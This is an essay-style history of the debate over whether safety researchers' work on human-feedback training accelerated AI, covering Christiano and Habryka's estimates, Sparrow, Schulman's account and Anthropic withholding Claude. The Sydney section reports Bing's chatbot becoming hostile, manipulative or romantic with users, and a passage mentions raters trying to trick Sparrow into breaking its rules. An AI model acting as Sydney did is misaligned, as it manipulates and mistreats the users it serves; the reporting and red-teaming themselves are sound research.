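Habryka was more worried about which companies would respond to the surge of interest. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, which he considered much less careful than the leading AI laboratories. He also expected AI regulation to have "a much harder time taking off" because both companies were investing heavily. One commenter thought the opposite might happen, since very large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

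Christiano's argument is strongest when useful systems are released gradually. He says ChatGPT caused a sensation because people had been underestimating language models since GPT-3. This reaction was the kind of sudden correction he wanted to avoid, although a longer delay might have made it larger.

Christiano also answered Habryka's spring 2022 complaint that human feedback hides warning signs. He thought companies could remove most of the faults that human feedback removes with cruder techniques, or use human feedback later when they needed it. He considered it unreasonably optimistic to hope that superficial problems would force developers to find deep solutions.

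### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect on AI was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. He thought most of this came from the competition between Google and Microsoft and from OpenAI's higher valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback.

Christiano thought Habryka gave a single event far too much credit. OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's earlier decision not to scale its language models aggressively and the success of AI start-ups had all affected investment too. If each received credit on the same scale, he argued, the shares would add up to vastly more than 100%.

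He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Independent influences don't add up directly, because some push investment up while others push it down. Their squares add up instead. If 100 independent factors each typically move investment by $10 billion in one direction or the other, the typical total movement is

√(100 × 10²) = 100

or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. There is room for many $10 billion effects in a market that varies this much.

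The disagreement shrank further when Christiano asked how much Habryka thought the world was investing in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. By that guess, ChatGPT's $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he hadn't realised Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and that he would probably accept the figure.

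The percentage depends heavily on that definition. One commenter doubted that large companies could spend so much so quickly. If a company invested an extra $50 billion in a year and spent $900,000 per new employee, including equipment, it would have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest more like $50 billion between them, in which case $10 billion would be 20% of their total.

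Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | Probably 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar | Similar to other AI investment | About 3–5 times as much |
| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano thought a 2–5% rise in total investment might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. A simple model gives a similar estimate. If investment doubles every year, it takes about a week and a half to grow by 2% and just under four weeks to grow by 5%, so a permanent increase of that size puts investment that far ahead of schedule. The effect on AI itself is probably smaller, because progress also depends on experienced researchers, and a company can't immediately get more of them by spending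 more.

Habryka expected much of the $10 billion to go directly to very powerful AI, while a typical dollar of AI investment paid for ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher still because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He also thought that the extra money would raise total investment rather than just replace other spending.

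The multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. Habryka said he had "randomly guessed" that a dollar spent on applications speeds up powerful AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent pursuing it directly, and that he was hugely uncertain about that number. Christiano gave no detailed calculation for his own range either.

These estimates cover the whole release of ChatGPT. If half of ChatGPT's effect came from human feedback, Habryka's range implies that human feedback accounted for 4–8 weeks of acceleration. The safety researchers' share would be smaller still if other people would soon have done the work. On Christiano's view, human feedback's share was close to zero, because training on example conversations would have produced a similar product.

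Long after publication, Christiano added a footnote to the essay because people were interpreting it in very different ways. His "wild guess" was that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

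In the footnote he said that this was, in some sense, "a big acceleration" and shouldn't be dismissed as unimportant. But he didn't think bringing a sudden awakening like ChatGPT forward by a week was a major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018.

Christiano found criticisms about revenue less compelling than the argument that safety researchers could have let others develop human feedback and spent the intervening years on ideas that worked with smaller models. Debate and similar methods had needed much larger models than he expected, which reduced the benefit of starting early but not the commercial effect. He also thought the strongest argument that people motivated by safety had done harm was that they had helped to train language models at all, and that human feedback was a smaller part of that argument.

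### Would example answers have been enough?

Christiano's claim that human feedback mattered little to revenue depends heavily on supervised fine-tuning being a good substitute. He based it partly on comparisons he had seen of two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with human-feedback training, and the comparisons suggested "real but modest" differences.

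OpenAI's published tests of InstructGPT suggest a larger difference. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 and 73.4% against the model trained only on example answers. These rates correspond to reward differences of about 1.7 and 1.0. If the differences can be added across comparisons, the example answers accounted for roughly two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3, and the later stages, which used additional human data, accounted for the rest.

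Habryka thought human-feedback training was much more flexible than training on example conversations. He said that writing enough good conversations to teach a chatbot every kind of behaviour would have been "a much greater pain", especially when the aim was to stop it from saying controversial things. He considered this the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that their underlying models were far weaker. He also thought that example answers give developers more detailed control over what a model learns.

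Another commenter, who admitted to being fairly uninformed, suggested that the methods might produce similar good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. This could reconcile Christiano's modest differences with Habryka's large commercial effect. Slightly better answers on average may not bring in much more revenue, but a company may refuse to release a model that insults one customer in a thousand.

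A cruder alternative to human-feedback training is to generate many answers to each request, score them with another model and show the user only the best one. In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Marks presented an example he had worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the square of the desired improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, about one answer in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, but only about one in 30,000 is at least four above. Filtering is therefore practical for small improvements but not for large ones, because a company would have to generate the extra answers for every request.

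A later experiment supports Christiano on average quality. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reward model. People rated its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. The two systems were built on different base models, so the result doesn't directly compare the two kinds of training. The researchers also found LIMA less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. That fits the suggestion that human feedback matters more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones.

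### The Sydney case

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users found that its internal codename was Sydney and that it could become hostile, manipulative or romantic, particularly in long conversations. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and fine-tuned it on sample dialogues without using human-feedback training.

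He reasoned that Microsoft had less than three months after ChatGPT's release to prepare a competitor, and that supervised fine-tuning is much simpler than reinforcement learning. He doubted that OpenAI would share its valuable feedback data. Sydney also repeated itself, as untuned GPT models often do. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering team, published a long description of Sydney's development that covered fine-tuning, testing and filters but didn't mention reinforcement learning. By 19 February the programmer Simon Willison (2023) had linked to the comment and said it matched some of his own suspicions.

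Habryka saw this as a natural experiment. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next-best method after human feedback, and the result was a product that Habryka called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use human feedback to fix it.

The evidence on how Microsoft trained Sydney is good but indirect. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Gwern took this as confirming his whole theory. But using GPT-4 doesn't prove that Microsoft skipped human feedback. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a model that needed more training, without specifying what kind of training.

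Even if Gwern was right, Sydney and ChatGPT differed in several ways besides human feedback.

| | ChatGPT at release | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage of training | Human feedback | Probably supervised fine-tuning |
| Underlying model | GPT-3.5 | An early GPT-4 |
| Live web search | No | Yes |
| Preparation | Years of work on human feedback at OpenAI | A rushed launch, by Gwern's account |

Web search made Sydney easier to provoke, because users could publish text about it online that it might find and treat as information about itself. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, also blamed a labelling fault that caused the model to mix up who had said what. During a long argument, the model could start predicting the user's next hostile message instead of replying.

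One commenter thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Both text-davinci-002 and Google's dialogue model LaMDA repeated themselves less than Sydney, although neither had received human-feedback training. Habryka found this quite plausible but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no human feedback, the chatbot would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

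Later events partly support his prediction. On 1 March, Parakhin described changes to the chatbot that included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Microsoft was using human feedback by then, though Parakhin's wording doesn't establish when it started or how much of the improvement came from it. Microsoft's quickest fix had been to limit the length of conversations.

"Economically unviable" was too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot online throughout, and Parakhin said that earlier versions had run for a year, mainly in India and Indonesia, without any complaints of this type. Gwern noted that some of those users had reported strange behaviour. The case also bears on Kokotajlo's premise that embarrassment would force companies to use human feedback. Microsoft launched a product that embarrassed it badly, and competing with Google apparently mattered more to it than avoiding embarrassment.

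Sydney is therefore fairly good evidence that hurried supervised fine-tuning can fail in public use, where human-feedback training had mostly worked. It can't show how well a careful team with good example conversations would have done, which was the subject of Christiano's claim.

### Had nobody else built it?

Habryka had another argument against replaceability. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own system for human-feedback training, except Anthropic. He didn't count Anthropic because many of the same people worked there.

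He overlooked DeepMind, which had published its work on Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow was a dialogue system that could search the web for evidence to support its answers. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on people's choices between its replies. It also had people try to trick Sparrow into breaking a list of written rules, and used their judgements to train a model that detected violations. DeepMind could therefore have trained an assistant with human feedback even if OpenAI had never released one, though it hadn't opened Sparrow to the public.

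But Sparrow is poor evidence that the method would have appeared without safety researchers. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language project, co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and DeepMind's safety team had worked on the 2017 experiments. Habryka had said he would be more impressed by teams "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement, and Sparrow doesn't clearly meet that standard.

Some examples are more independent, but they are smaller or use different methods. Böhm's group had its summarising model by 2019, and Google had built LaMDA. These examples suggest that others would eventually have found a way to make a useful chatbot, but they don't show how soon.

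The answer also depends on whose absence one imagines. If Christiano had chosen a different project in 2017, Irving, Leike or Schulman might well have done similar work within a year or two. If everyone concerned about AI safety had stayed away from this work, the delay could have been much longer, since no large laboratory is known to have built such a system without them before ChatGPT.

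## 2023–2026: how participants and critics later described what they had expected

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, Christiano and his critics had set out most of their disagreement about how much human feedback had sped up AI. Later interviews and books are more useful for information about the laboratories' plans before the release. Much of this information comes from memory because little of it was public at the time.

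### Was it worth it?

In October 2023, Dwarkesh Patel challenged Christiano on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that Christiano had invented the method behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano accepted much of this. He described AI as a collection of technologies that includes getting a system to do what people want. In his view, anyone who improves that part helps AI work, for bad purposes as well as good ones. An authoritarian ruler, for example, depends on the cooperation of many people, and obedient AI systems could replace them.

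He still thought alignment was the wrong thing to hold back. If alignment were bad enough, people wouldn't build AI systems at all, but he called this one of the least efficient ways to keep society safe from them. He would much rather people had less computing power or less powerful models.

Patel also asked Christiano how he had picked a research problem that ended up in a product with millions of users. Christiano said it wasn't a hard case. He described human feedback as a natural step that other people would probably have taken, which made his work "mostly a case of acceleration". His earlier writing supports this, since he said in April 2022 that companies were adopting the method faster than they otherwise would. His answer fits less well with his recollection that most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought the method impractical. Both can be true, but if most researchers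 dismissed the idea, somebody else might have taken longer to try it.

He thought the excitement over ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure, and he was glad to see the policy discussions it had started. He expected later events to offset much of any speedup or slowdown in AI. If developers slowed down for a year, he guessed, they would later make up half to two-thirds of the delay by picking up the easy improvements faster, so powerful AI would arrive only four to six months later. If the same holds in reverse, a product that sped AI up by six weeks would bring powerful AI forward by two or three weeks.

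Patel was puzzled that alignment research could be worth doing if it shortened the time left for alignment research. Christiano replied that if lost research time were the only harm from faster AI, alignment work could never come out negative. That is right for the field as a whole, because extra time is useless to a field that does nothing with it. It isn't right for every project. Suppose 500 people are working on alignment in the last year before powerful AI arrives. One week of their work is

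500 / 52 ≈ 10 researcher-years

A project that took five researcher-years and brought powerful AI forward by a week would take more work away from the field than it added. It could still be worthwhile if later researchers depended on its results, which is what Christiano and Cotra had claimed about work on human feedback.

Overall, Christiano judged that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds up AI by close to a year. He therefore still thought the work had been worth doing.

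Leike was more positive. In the summer of 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked him for the biggest success in technical AI safety, and he chose human-feedback training. He called its commercial impact "really good" because it showed that alignment could add value to real systems and was worth investing in. He had likewise written in 2022 that he wanted companies to adopt alignment methods for their own reasons.

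He was less sure about ChatGPT itself. He thought it would probably have been better to release it "a little bit later", but that the public would have found out how good language models were anyway. If anything, he was surprised that this had taken so long. No estimate he made before the release is known, so his view that the reaction was overdue relies on his memory.

A listener asked Leike why he didn't leave commercially useful alignment work to people who would do it for the money. Leike answered that if there are two ways to build very powerful AI and one is much better aligned, people will want to buy that one, so the commercial value is unavoidable. He repeated OpenAI's 2022 argument that the tuning used too little computing to teach models fundamentally new skills, and added that tuning's share of the computing was even smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3. Kokotajlo's argument about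 getting products to market sooner did not depend on models learning new skills.

Leike also recalled that only three to five people had been working on human feedback two years earlier. By 2023, he said, OpenAI had more than 100 people on alignment, counting everyone who worked on human feedback. The earlier figure may be too low, since the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 has 20 authors, though they probably didn't all work on it full-time. Either way, the number of people working on the method rose steeply once it was in a successful product. This was what Pace had feared in 2021 and part of what Leike had hoped for.

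### Why the safety team wanted larger models

Amodei has described a more direct link between human feedback and AI capabilities. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit. They had also believed that scaling alone wouldn't give a model good values, so developers also needed alignment.

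He went further in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in 2024. He said that human feedback on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. If so, the wish to use human feedback helped to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, and so affected capabilities years before human feedback improved any product.

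Evidence from the time supports some of this. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered dialogue systems too weak for debate, and in 2019 the safety team used GPT-2 for its first published language experiments. Amodei also told the journalist Karen Hao in a 2019 interview that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The interview is better evidence than a later recollection, although the book in which Hao quotes it, her OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, didn't come out until 2025.

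"The whole reason" is an exaggeration. In the same conversation another co-founder added that the safety team had also studied scaling to forecast AI trends, so that others would take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. Christiano had said in 2023 that Radford's work on GPT had nothing to do with alignment. In Hao's account, other leaders at OpenAI had their own reasons to want a very large GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet he could.

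Without the safety team, OpenAI would probably still have built larger models, but perhaps not as quickly. Hao writes that Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale more gradually.

Hao also reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible without releasing it immediately, so that the company would have a longer lead. This implies that he was already thinking about competitors in 2019. Hilton, by contrast, wrote in August 2022 that he didn't think OpenAI had predicted the competition that GPT-3 set off. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can expect rivals eventually without realising how much their own product will speed them up. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its API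 in June 2020. According to Hao, Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had made decisions like this one in advance while letting people believe they had a say.

Hao reports that after Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, arguing for the benefits of scaling up language models. Irving had wanted language models so that he could test debate. DeepMind put more resources into them only after it saw GPT-3. The memo dates from the period, but the public knows about it only through Hao, who does not discuss the commercial effect of human feedback in her account of it.

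Christiano had already conceded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that safety researchers were more open to criticism for helping to train language models at all than for working on human feedback. Amodei's account makes the two criticisms harder to separate, because a researcher who scaled up a model in order to apply human feedback to it did both.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's instruction-following models were an attempt to make base models easier to prompt. His account agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022.

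The chat assistant grew out of WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. People usually have follow-up questions, and their questions sometimes need clarifying, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. The team used GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on the assistant for most of that year.

In the 2022 argument over WebGPT, Habryka had expected the project to greatly increase the economic returns from AI. He picked out the right project, since it led to ChatGPT, but he had been thinking of a model that browses the web. Schulman said that the team ended up playing down browsing because the model already knew so much.

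Schulman's team let friends and family try the assistant and considered a public release. No published forecasts of a public chatbot are known, but OpenAI's employees were discussing one in 2022, so their absence does not prove that nobody had the idea.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first versions tuned to follow instructions excited everyone, though they were unreliable and sometimes "pretty unhinged". Schulman remembers that people then forgot about chat for a while, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect its chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. He recalled being excited about help with coding and about how much better the chat model was at identifying its own limitations.

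Schulman also gave a reason for the chat format's success that is missing from the earlier papers. He said the instruction-following models had a vague task, roughly to continue a text in a helpful way, which confused both the model and the people supplying the training data. Everybody has some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation, so with chat the data became more consistent, and so did the model's personality. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had singled out dialogue because its goal is hard to define without a human participant, and Schulman found that people recognise that goal easily.

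Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman answered, "Not exactly." He said an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, but only through several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. A single round of training on human-written examples wouldn't have been enough, he said, because a model has trouble fitting even excellent examples that differ from what it would write itself.

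Schulman's account falls between the positions Christiano and Habryka took in early 2023. It supports Christiano's claim that developers could have managed without reinforcement learning, but also Habryka's claim that a set of good example conversations wouldn't have been enough. People would still have had to keep correcting the model, which is human feedback in the broad sense.

Christiano and Habryka had also argued about whether Schulman would have done this work if Christiano hadn't done his. Schulman said that GPT-2 hadn't fully convinced him and that he and his team turned to language models after GPT-3. This confirms Christiano's account of what motivated Schulman, but it doesn't show whether a forceful argument about commercial effects would have dissuaded him, as Habryka believed.

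### Nielsen's criticism

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argued in 2023 that practical alignment work was "extremely accelerationist". He compared ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn within a day in 2016 because users got it to write racist posts. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only on their inside pages. He likened alignment techniques to the system that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, so they would threaten nobody. Alignment, he said, makes AI attractive to customers, developers, investors and governments.

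Nielsen admired Christiano's willingness to examine his own work but thought he was only partly facing up to how much that work would hasten dangerous AI. Nielsen saw a dilemma, because practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems but also brings dangerous ones closer. He didn't conclude that researchers should stop.

Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in April 2022, also starting from the embarrassment that an unaligned product would cause. Microsoft kept Sydney online despite the embarrassment, which seems to count against both arguments. But by then ChatGPT had shown that a chatbot could attract a huge audience. If Sydney had come first, Microsoft might have taken it offline, as it did with Tay.

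The strongest reply starts from Nielsen's premise, which Christiano also accepted when he described alignment as part of the basket. Nobody would build a bomb that explodes at random, but companies could have used the cruder methods Christiano had already pointed to until somebody else developed human feedback. Nielsen's analogy leaves out this comparison between a good control system now and a worse one for a year or two. The reply is weaker if the crude methods work poorly, and Schulman's answer to Patel suggests that a good assistant needed more than the simplest of them.

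One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that if companies need alignment to sell AI, they will pay for it, which should reassure anyone who feared they would neglect it. Russell had said so in 2015. The commenter also pointed out that a model that reliably obeys its user will obey a malicious one, so progress on control makes misuse easier. Neither point covers the faults that Wentworth worried about, which customers can't see and so won't pay to remove.

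Some later critics treat human feedback and the scaling of GPT as one story, in which safety researchers built large models and then made them fit to sell. One of these critics guessed in 2025 that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. The best evidence for that guess comes from Hao, who concluded that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. Google's leaders had turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, then head of its research division, to pool the company's computing for one giant model. Meta's leaders weren't interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without explaining exactly what it was for.

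If Hao is right, companies failed to pursue a very valuable opportunity for more than two years after GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with the argument, which Christiano and Cotra both used in 2021, that developers rarely overlook valuable improvements for long. But Hao reached her conclusion in hindsight, and executives who missed the opportunity had no way of knowing how large it was.

Her reporting also supports the opposing view. After GPT-3, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta already wanted to build large language models, and Google had its own chatbots. The researchers lacked money and permission, but any sufficiently impressive product might have helped them get both. The critic's "few years" therefore reflects the combined effect of OpenAI's funding, GPT-3, the chat interface and human feedback. It can be attributed to human feedback alone only if nobody could have built an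 impressive chatbot without it.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

In April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Bai and colleagues described an assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. It is much harder to establish what the company expected to happen if it released such a system.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said that it generally didn't publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had now begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

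Later accounts of Anthropic's decision not to release Claude are more dramatic. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 employees. It reports that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune but worried about what it might do to the world. In February 2026, Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release "would kick off an arms race", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He called the decision "very commercially expensive". According to NDTV's summary of the interview, he thought other companies might have felt pressure to launch their own models without proper safety checks.

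Anthropic certainly kept Claude from the public. According to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, it gave some outside researchers access from 2022, before Claude was on sale. The evidence for its motive comes from statements made after ChatGPT's release, and the words "arms race" come from an interview more than three years later. The March 2023 explanation suggests the same motive, since a company that waits for the gap to narrow is trying not to push the public frontier forward, but by then everybody could see a race.

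A forum commenter later recalled talking to Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. As the commenter remembered it, Anthropic's policy was to build the most advanced models for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid starting a race. If the memory is accurate, Amodei expected that a release could start a race before anyone had seen that happen. Others disagreed about how widely known any such policy was. Someone closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed said they had basically never heard of it until 2024, while another person relayed an Anthropic employee's claim that it was common knowledge in 2022. These accounts are all recollections, and some are second-hand.

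In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute interview from 4 March 2022, Dario Amodei described the founders as people who had thought about AI safety for years, and he listed the original work on human preferences among their projects. This gives a little support to his account of their general motives, but the interview came before the decision about Claude, so it can't confirm his reasons for that decision.

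A new company of 50 people also had ordinary reasons to hold back a chatbot. Serving the public takes computing power and staff, and in mid-2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. The decision looks like a much bigger sacrifice now than it could have then. Still, Amodei's explanation is plausible, and if it is true, Anthropic's leaders had foreseen how ChatGPT would affect competition and why.

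Their publications are harder to reconcile with this fear. In April 2022 Anthropic had published its assistant's training method and helpfulness data, and anyone building a competitor could use both. Perhaps the company thought a paper would reach researchers, whereas a public chatbot would reach executives and investors. That would fit Hao's finding that the large sums moved only after ChatGPT.

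In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote that safety research requires large models and that this forces "a difficult trade-off". He wrote that developers must avoid letting safety research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but he also warned against excessive caution by the most safety-conscious researchers.

Withholding Claude delayed the race by about six months at most, since ChatGPT appeared that November. One commenter gave a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Schulman's account makes this less likely, because his team's assistant grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project, and used a model that had finished training before the first Claude existed. News of Claude could still have influenced when OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT.
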